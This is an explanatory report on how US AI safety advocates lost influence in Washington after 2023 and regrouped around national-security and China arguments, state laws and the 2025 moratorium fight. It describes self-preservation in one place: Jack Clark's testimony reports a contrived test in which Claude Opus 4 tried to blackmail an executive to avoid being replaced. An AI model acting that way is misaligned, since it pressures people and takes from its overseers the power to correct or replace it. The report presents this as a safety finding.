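# How AI safety advocates regrouped in Washington after the setbacks of 2025

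## How AI safety lost its standing in Washington, 2023 to spring 2025

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press governments to guard against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. They found an audience in Washington in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They lost most of it early in 2025, when the second Trump administration dropped safety as a federal aim in favor of competition with China. By that spring, several news outlets were treating the safety lobby as beaten, a view paraphrased here as "the doomers have lost." "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

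Advocates are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a mass scale, whether because someone misuses an AI system (to design a pathogen, for example) or because the system escapes human control. Their proposals target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term "AI safety" is less precise, which hurt the advocates considerably. Politico's *The Fault Lines of AI Safety* (2026), the announcement of a panel discussion, called the term a "political Rorschach test". Some people use it to mean protection against existential threats, while others use it to mean the protection of children and workers, or national defence.

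### The network and its money

Much of the advocates' money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement that values evidence about which giving does the most good. Many of the movement's members rank AI among the main threats to human survival.

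In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation had effectively created in 2022, with nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Each of then Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

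Think tanks received far larger sums. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, almost its whole budget. RAND, an older and bigger research institute, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement that AI posed a "risk of extinction", received a $5.2 million grant.

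The best-known request was for licensing, which would require a company to get the government's permission to work on the most advanced models. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent out a detailed licensing proposal and said that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had seen it. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, later included the idea in a legislative framework.

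Most of the outside experts in Bordelon's report were critical. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, and that licences would entrench the few companies able to comply. Those companies included OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no equity, and that rules for frontier models would burden the rich companies, not smaller ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Bordelon found a 2022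 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it did not require any particular worldview.

Bordelon established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but gave no example of a fellow shaping a bill to suit a donor. The charge that Anthropic wanted licences to keep out competitors also doesn't fit very well with its co-founder Jack Clark's public opposition to licensing in June 2023. The suspicion took hold anyway. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described people in Washington wondering whether the movement's technology donors were using safety to shield leading firms from competition. It also reported unease, particularly among Black lawmakers, about how white and privileged the movement was.

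### Losing ground before the election

The advocates were late to start direct lobbying. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety both registered their first lobbyists at the end of 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of that year, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to make developers liable for "severe harms", to require permits for "high-risk" systems and to let regulators pause a project in a clear emergency.

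Industry was by then lobbying in much greater numbers. In May 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* cited a Time magazine count of 451 organisations that had lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. It also cited a new Politico report that IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were spending tens of millions of dollars on a campaign to block strict rules on advanced AI and "get lawmakers to worry about China instead". Christopher Padilla, IBM's chief lobbyist, told Politico that IBM's people had outmaneuvered the safety lobby, which had fewer ties in Washington and knew less about how it worked.

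Padilla was boasting and the newsletter's publisher was on the losing side of the fight, so the lawmakers in Politico's report are better evidence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called himself "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023 and had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, Lieu said that being scared was not enough to legislate on and asked what specific threat a law would stop. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, told Politico that licensing was "the wrong path". Both leaders of the task force were therefore skeptical of the advocates' main proposal six months before Trump's election.

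Smaller companies also joined in. Axios (2024) reported in May that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were stepping up their visits to lawmakers' offices. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 1,332 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2022, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone who raised AI even once, and many of these people had no particular objection to safety rules. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) said that banks, hospitals and defence firms suddenly needed a position on AI. But safety advocates, a small group asking for unusual rules, now had to compete with all of them for lawmakers' attention.

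Much of the industry's lobbying consisted of educating Congress. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist of a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that on AI "we are pushing on an open door". The Center for AI Policy replied that industry deserved a say, but that the big companies were using it to block every mandatory safeguard instead of helping to narrow the bad ones. Some of those companies had sounded different a year earlier. Within fifteen months, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against what the AI Now Institute calls a minor safety provision. The institute also criticizes the safety camp, arguing that talk of existential risk had crowded out attention to the harms that companies were already causing.

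The clearest defeat of 2024 for AI safety advocates came in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. The bill would have required safety testing of powerful models before release.

Congress passed no broad AI law either. The advocates' two gains at the federal level, an executive order and the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), both came from the executive branch. President Biden's order of October 2023, which RAND played a key role in drafting, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. AISI was a small office in the Commerce Department. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and the institute had no statute of its own to protect it.

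### The race with China as a case against safety rules

Race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest the United States must win against China, replaced safety in federal policy. It goes back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its use since then. (Transformer is a publication on AI policy whose main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, so it shares a donor with many of the advocates.) According to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate,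 then investigating Facebook's handling of personal data, that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used the rivalry to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget.

People who worried about safety also helped build the framing. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, aimed chiefly at China. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, founded CSET and went on to run RAND, was one of the officials whose work led to the controls. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips. The reasoning was that whoever reached AGI first might hold a lasting advantage, so the United States should slow China where it was weakest.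 This left room for safety rules at home, because if chip controls secured a lead, the United States could give up some of it to proceed more carefully.

The industry's version left much less room for regulation, because it took the contest as given and assumed that China would not restrain its own developers. On that view, every rule that slowed an American company helped China. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2024 a website paid for by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements on the same theme in 2025. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman took the argument into elections with a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums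 independently of candidates.

The evidence for the assumption about China was mixed. Transformer points out that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool computing power to build it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, as a sign that ideas about safety were spreading there as well. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. The Chinese state's plans also do not show how far Chinese companies are behind American ones, and Washington became alarmed about that gap in January 2025.

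### January to June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January, his first day back in office. On the same day DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model good enough to make investors doubt the American lead. Nvidia's shares suffered record losses, and an influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was quick to argue that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The timing rules out DeepSeek as the cause of the repeal, but R1 gave the repeal a justification that did not depend on whether the order had worked.

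Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's new position on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Earlier summits in the series had put safety first, but Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration, and days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Tech Brew (2025) observed that the mood had also changed well beyond Washington, whether or not Washington had prompted it.

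The American institute, AISI, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It drew up guidelines and tested new models with the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Its director had announced early in February that she was leaving, and nobody from the institute had been invited to Paris. On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were to fall on staff still on probation, which typically covers their first year in the job. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that this included most of AISI's staff because the institute was so new.

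The administration's motive is unclear. Axios wrote that it might be targeting the institute because of its subject, or might have picked the employees who were easiest to fire. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing and wanted the world to follow American standards.

The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute (AISI) but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department also gave it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the administration directed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, which was close to what AISI had been doing.

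The word "safety" had evidently become a problem. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that it was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship on race and gender. The belief had some basis, since "AI safety" sometimes did cover misinformation and diversity. Leicht, in *No More Neutral Experts*, attributes the advocates' trouble to a change in their audience. In 2023 politicians had no settled view of AI safety, so advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies. Two years later, politicians associated AI safety with Biden-style tech regulation and no longer saw the people briefing them as neutral experts.

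### What reporters saw and what they inferred

Press assessments of AI safety's standing in Washington grew bleaker between February and April. In February Axios wrote that the era when Republicans were willing to talk about safety was ending quickly, citing the planned dismissals and Vance's speech. The people it quoted on the cuts were critics of them: an unnamed former senior Commerce official who had worked with AISI, a former deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, a Democratic member of Congress and Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In Fortune, Meyer went further, calling the institute "effectively done for". By the end of April Axios wrote, in a review of Trump's first 100 days, that "the focus on AI safety is now all but dead in D.C." It cited the scrapped orders, Vance's speech and the layoffs that had "gutted" NIST.

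*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) appeared in Palladium magazine on 31 January, before most of this happened. Its judgement was harsher: people who feared AI had only ever managed to speed it up, and were about to do so again. Because this criticism covered the movement's whole history, a friendlier White House would not have resolved it.

The reporting showed that the advocates had lost the executive branch. The order had been revoked, the institute had lost staff and then been renamed, and the vice president had mocked their central concern in front of foreign governments. The evidence that they had lost Congress was weaker. Axios itself noted that the Senate's bipartisan AI meetings under Biden had produced no legislative package, so the advocates had lost only the prospect of a law there. In February, Obernolte was still planning a bill on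 the institute that would have renamed it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

Some of the Biden administration's policy also outlived the change of government. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists instructions to federal agencies, worded much like Biden's, that require human oversight and risk management for "high-impact AI". It also notes that the United States stayed in the international network of safety institutes, which has since dropped "safety" from its name. States were still free to pass their own AI laws, so Republicans in Congress soon sought a ten-year ban on such laws through preemption, federal action that overrides state law.

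Lobbying for safety rules continued. By mid-2025, Politico was reporting on how much Anthropic and OpenAI had expanded their lobbying in Washington. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* cites that article and adds that the White House was reportedly annoyed with Anthropic for working against its policies. It also mentions a new advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI.

The advocates who spoke to reporters in February had begun to use the administration's language. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which closed later that year, told Meyer that the cuts would save a trivial sum and do immense damage to national security, and Carson called them "a gift to China".

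## Arguing from national security and competition with China, 2025

Green-Lowe and Carson used the language of security to defend an existing office. Over the following months, other advocates rebuilt their whole case around security. They argued that China might steal American models, that terrorists might use them to make weapons, and that a system that slipped out of its developers' control would threaten the country much as a hostile state does. Instead of licensing, advocates making the security case in 2025 called for tighter export controls on chips, protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief can copy), and government tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

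### Superintelligence as a weapons problem

The most elaborate version of this argument was *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). The paper argued that governments should handle superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, as they handle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It put loss of control on the same list of threats as rival states and terrorists. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI.

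Hendrycks and colleagues' main idea is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state rushing to build a superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and become strong enough to dominate the others, for instance by locating their nuclear submarines. Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and they have the means, from a cyberattack that spoils a training run to a strike on a data centre. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but concede that to maintain it, states would have to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and give each other some view into them.

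The rest of "Superintelligence Strategy" is closer to ordinary legislation. It says governments should track advanced chips as they do uranium, using shipping records and location features built into the chips. Developers should guard their weights and block malicious users. The paper also calls for AI-enabled weapons and more chip factories in the United States, and it rejects voluntary industry pauses as unable to stop the race. Guided by the paper, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm concentrated on chip location and on strengthening the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

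### Two races

On 25 June 2025 Mark Beall testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now lobbied for the AI Policy Network, which tries to get Congress to take the dangers of superintelligence seriously. Beall (2025) told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial and military advantage, which he said America should win. The second was to superintelligence, and it set "humanity against time" because people might be unable to control the result.

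Beall proposed to "protect, promote and prepare". Protecting meant stopping the Chinese military from buying, stealing or downloading American technology. Promoting meant deregulation and faster adoption of AI by the armed forces. To prepare, he asked Congress for a classified programme to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons, and he suggested narrow talks with Beijing.

Beall's written statement was blunter than his speech. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the country might need a treaty. Neither phrase appears in his opening remarks in the hearing transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He spoke of a "crisis" where he had written "existential crisis", and he assured members that he was not proposing to send China a Facebook friend request and that the country could not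 risk being "doomers".

Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, argued similarly for Anthropic that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient". He described a contrived test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Clark wanted CAISI to test for such behaviour as well as for security risks, and he wanted stronger chip controls. He argued that American companies could manage such dangers at home but that nobody in America could do so in China.

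The committee was partly receptive. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was drafting an AGI Safety Act. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair, asked first about chips. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst on the same panel, worried that too much of the conversation was about "all the bad things that could happen".

Moolenaar's own bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification on advanced chips and oblige American companies to tell the government when they detected diversion. Beall backed it, citing an estimate that smugglers had brought about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in the previous year. The estimate came from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which works on risks from advanced AI. Congress was slow to act, and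 in June 2026 a House committee was still considering whether to take up a bipartisan package of export-control bills.

The administration was less steady than the committee. In April 2025 it restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip made by Nvidia, and by July it had reversed itself. The author of an April essay in UnHerd had divided Washington's China hawks into those who wanted to speed America up and those who wanted to slow China down, and expected officials to favour the second course the more they feared AI itself. Advocates needed that second kind of hawk. But a president who saw chips mainly as exports had no such fear to restrain him. The dispute was still going in January 2026, when a witness in FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "myths" were leading policymakers toward a losing path. (FDD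 is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank.)

### What entered the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which set out the administration's overall policy. The plan opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and puts the removal of "red tape" first, but later includes a good deal of what the security-minded advocates had asked for. The table draws on the plan's text in *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

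| Request | What the administration told agencies to do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | Explore location verification with industry; work with intelligence agencies on enforcement | No duty on chip companies |
| Tighter controls on chipmaking | Develop export controls on component subsystems as well as whole machines | Needs allies to do the same |
| Protection of model weights | Help developers defend themselves against hackers and insiders | No security standard for companies to meet |
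| Tests of frontier models | Have CAISI evaluate cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks | Relies on partnership with developers |
| Screening of DNA orders | Make federally funded institutions use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers | Covers only recipients of federal research money |
| Work on loss of control | Start a research programme on interpretability (explaining why a model gives a particular output), control and robustness | Aims at dependable systems for defence; no equivalent of Beall's classified tests |

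Only the chipmaking controls and the DNA rule would require anyone outside government to do anything. The rest was research, voluntary cooperation and enforcement of existing rules.

Several safety-minded groups were nevertheless pleased. IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* lists location verification among several IAPS priorities that the administration had adopted. ARI, which Carson leads, praised the investment in interpretability. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, was particularly excited about testing frontier models, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that it had been unclear whether CAISI would survive the change of administration.

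Fortune's reporter had the opposite impression of the launch. In *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) described it as a victory lap for "accelerationists", who want to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible, and judged that they had almost entirely displaced the people who worked on safety under Biden. Goldman was right about who held power, but the people who had lost their access still saw some of their proposals in the plan. That can happen when the proposals also suit the people in power, and it makes it hard to say how much the advocates achieved. IAPS can show that the plan matched its advice, but defence think tanks had given some of the same advice, and China hawks wanted chip controls for their own reasons.

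The worry about theft later gained support close to the president. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, urged Congress to take decisive action against China's "illicit campaign" to acquire American AI capabilities.

### Leicht's objection to a change of name

Anton Leicht had warned in early 2025, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, that a move to "AI security" would probably fail. He argued that advocates succeeded in 2023 because politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted somebody to explain it. Safety experts explained it and included their warnings. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several of them and went on to found the first AI safety institute. By 2025 politicians had heard about AI and thought they understood it, so experts could no longer shape their first impressions.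 Politicians could also easily look up which side an expert had taken in the fight over SB 1047.

Advocates therefore needed ordinary political leverage, and Leicht found three kinds missing:

- They had no voters. People told pollsters that they favoured safety rules, but did not rank the issue among those they cared about most. Leicht traces this partly to effective altruism's early decision to be an elite movement.
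- They had no party. Few Democrats protested when Vance disowned safety in Paris. Safety was Democratic enough to attract retaliation and not Democratic enough to benefit when Democrats won.
- They had no cheap policies. Congress does pass bipartisan bills quietly, a process sometimes known as "Secret Congress", but only when neither party gains by picking a fight. Rules that might slow growth or cost America its lead over China offer an easy fight to pick.

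Leicht did not think advocates could count on an accident to rescue them, since the first serious one might be a catastrophe. He thought a new name would not help either, because congressional staff would notice if the "head of AI security" arrived with the same requests that the "head of AI safety" had made a year before. Advocates would have to make real concessions to win bipartisan support, and Leicht asked which of their 2023 recommendations they were willing to give up. Adding secure data centres and hawkish export controls to the old list had not worked. He also advised against seeking quick wins through state bills and broad alliances, a course other advocates were about to take.

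Events that summer supported much of this. The administration accepted proposals that placed little burden on its allies, such as research and voluntary tests, but none of the strict rules on developers that advocates had sought in 2023. The H20 restriction, a security measure that was expensive for Nvidia, lasted about three months. Beall had made concessions of the sort Leicht recommended, including a call for deregulation, and he got a hearing before a Republican chair.

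Leicht was too pessimistic about names, though. AISI kept much of its work when it became CAISI, so the new name did help protect what it was already doing. But the administration chose that name, and advocates who relabel their own work don't have the same authority. Leicht also wrote as if export controls had already failed as a way to gain support, but by July the administration had agreed on them as an aim, at least on paper.

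### The Center for AI Policy and the money for advocacy

The Center for AI Policy was more direct. It told Congress that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through bioweapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, or people's gradual loss of power to machines. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced systems and let a small federal office block a release if the audit was inadequate. It would also have allowed groups of people to sue after an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in damage. The group too made some concessions, revising the bill in April 2025 to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, hoping to appeal to Republicans.

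In less than two years, with about six full-time staff on average, the center held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe, its director, reported that three of those offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills. He kept the offices' names confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. The center also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024, which would have spent $5 million on customer checks for sellers of synthetic DNA. The Action Plan later went further on the same problem, although there is no evidence that the bill inspired it.

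In 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for donations, saying that the center would otherwise have to close within 30 days. It did close, and its staff later said they were partly responsible. They said they had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise, and that disagreements about direction had contributed to the early departure of two founding members. They also admitted that they did not really know what their work had achieved.

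They also blamed donors. By their estimate, less than 3 percent of the money for AI safety went to direct advocacy, or roughly $20 million out of perhaps $800 million a year, and AI governance researchers outnumbered advocates by at least three to one. The 3 percent figure is uncertain because many donors keep their grants private, and the staff's own estimates ranged from 1 to 15 percent. It also leaves out most of the network that had alarmed Politico in 2023, because think tanks and congressional fellowships do not count as direct advocacy.

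Donors had reasons for caution. A clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades, and a weak group may use up the little time that congressional staff have for AI. Green-Lowe's colleagues answered that AI was becoming partisan anyway, and that a staffer who had met one advocate was more likely to meet another. Tax law also discourages giving, because Americans cannot deduct gifts to the type of nonprofit that can lobby without limit, and many foundations cannot give to one at all.

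The center's closure is therefore weak evidence about whether warning Congress plainly of catastrophe works. Its donors gave up on it before the answer was clear, and a group with a softer message and the same hiring problems might also have closed.

The imbalance left people who wanted to work in advocacy with few jobs and almost no way to enter the field. According to the center's former staff, more than ten programmes trained newcomers for AI safety research in 2025, but none trained them directly for advocacy. Most working advocates had at least ten years of professional experience. Several of the surviving groups, including Beall's, were themselves looking for money, so even new hires could not assume their jobs would last. Someone early in a career had a better chance of starting in research, or of learning advocacy on another issue first.

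### Whether race arguments feed the race

Telling a government that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon may persuade it to build one. Landau-Taylor had already made this criticism in January 2025, citing the movement's dealings with entrepreneurs. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by an institute that warned about AI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at an AI safety conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor expected politicians to respond as entrepreneurs had. Washington would fund AI for military purposes, probably with the same researchers, rather than use regulation to stop its development.

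Some of what followed fits this prediction. At the June hearing, Republican Representative Zach Nunn used the phrase "the Manhattan Project of our generation", as Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported. The Action Plan also told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. But private companies continued to do the research, and the race framing was years older than the advocates' security campaign, so the campaign could have strengthened that framing but not created it.

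Defenders of the movement also say Landau-Taylor misunderstands why they want more time. He assumes they are waiting for wiser governments, and points out that American institutions have been getting worse. But many of them want time for technical research on keeping AI under control, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. Some add that government interest could help, because safety spending is small enough to grow many times over while spending on AI development is already enormous, though this depends on officials funding both.

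Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the race already exists and that the threat of sabotage might restrain it. Beall (2025) wanted to keep the two races distinct, and told an audience in May, in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, that "conflating these races invites catastrophe." Yet in the same talk he was prepared to accept nationalisation of AI development if necessary, which is close to the outcome Landau-Taylor feared.

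The disagreement is about whether officials who accept the first half of Beall's message will also act on the second. In 2025 they mostly did not. The Action Plan addressed the commercial and military race, and its diplomacy consisted of alliances against China. In June 2026 Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, still saw little sign of a US-China arms control agreement on AI. The two countries did schedule talks for that September. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged both governments to use them to discuss loss of control and the pace of development, but warned against expecting a treaty.

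## State laws and new allies on the right, from May 2025

While the administration argued over chips and China, state legislatures were writing most of the country's AI law. According to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the free-market R Street Institute, American legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority in the states. Adam Thierer, an R Street analyst, had suggested a year earlier that Congress stop states from regulating AI for a "learning period". In May 2025 House Republicans took up the idea and put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package, which passed the House by a single vote.

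Supporters said that companies could not work under fifty sets of rules and that China would benefit if they tried. Congress has overridden state law before, on matters such as trucking and food labels, but it normally puts a federal rule in its place. The moratorium included none, which made it close to unprecedented, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the newsletter Obsolete. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority. Anthropic disagreed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

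### Who opposed the moratorium

Safety advocates organised part of the opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies on AI safety, worked with child-safety organisations such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction to arrange a letter from state legislators, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The letter drew 260 signatures from all 50 states, and MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counted 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats among the signatories. ARI also ran a petition with two progressive groups, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. It had more than 25,000 signatures by early June, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025). Demand Progress, another progressive group, had already gathered more than 140 organisations,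 including groups of teachers, artists and tech workers, for its own letter, *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025).

Much of the resistance arose independently of these groups. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors' letter. Its signers supported "American AI dominance" but would not give up their power to protect their citizens.

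The opponents had different reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, and that the legislature could not act again for two years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who admitted she had voted for the House bill without knowing the clause was in it, objected on states' rights grounds. She also said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, worried about jobs and about the power of a few technology executives.

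Some of the objections were religious. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traced evangelical unease to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called it blasphemous to try to build a mind greater than the human mind. These objections are closer to the safety advocates' fear of losing control than complaints about chatbots and children are, although they rest on quite different premises.

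### The Cruz–Blackburn deal and the vote

The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but each provision has to affect the budget. Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that took the money and regulated AI would also risk its share of a $42.5 billion broadband fund. The Senate parliamentarian, who applies the budget rules, allowed the clause. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that he was shocked, because he had expected the rules to block it.

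On the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. The moratorium would now last five years and would exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that states would have to prove their laws met this condition.

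Blackburn left the deal within 24 hours, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reconstructs the events of 30 June. That morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show to attack what the two men called "AI amnesty". By Davis's count, 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support, while Davis urged Trump's aides to keep the president quiet. That night Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, offered an amendment to delete the provision. It passed 99 to 1 at about four in the morning.

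The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the moratorium, and every Democrat was expected to join them, which split the Senate 50 to 50. Susan Collins of Maine then gave the opponents a majority. Supporters waited for Trump to endorse the moratorium. When he did not, the remaining Republicans had no reason to vote for an unpopular measure that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

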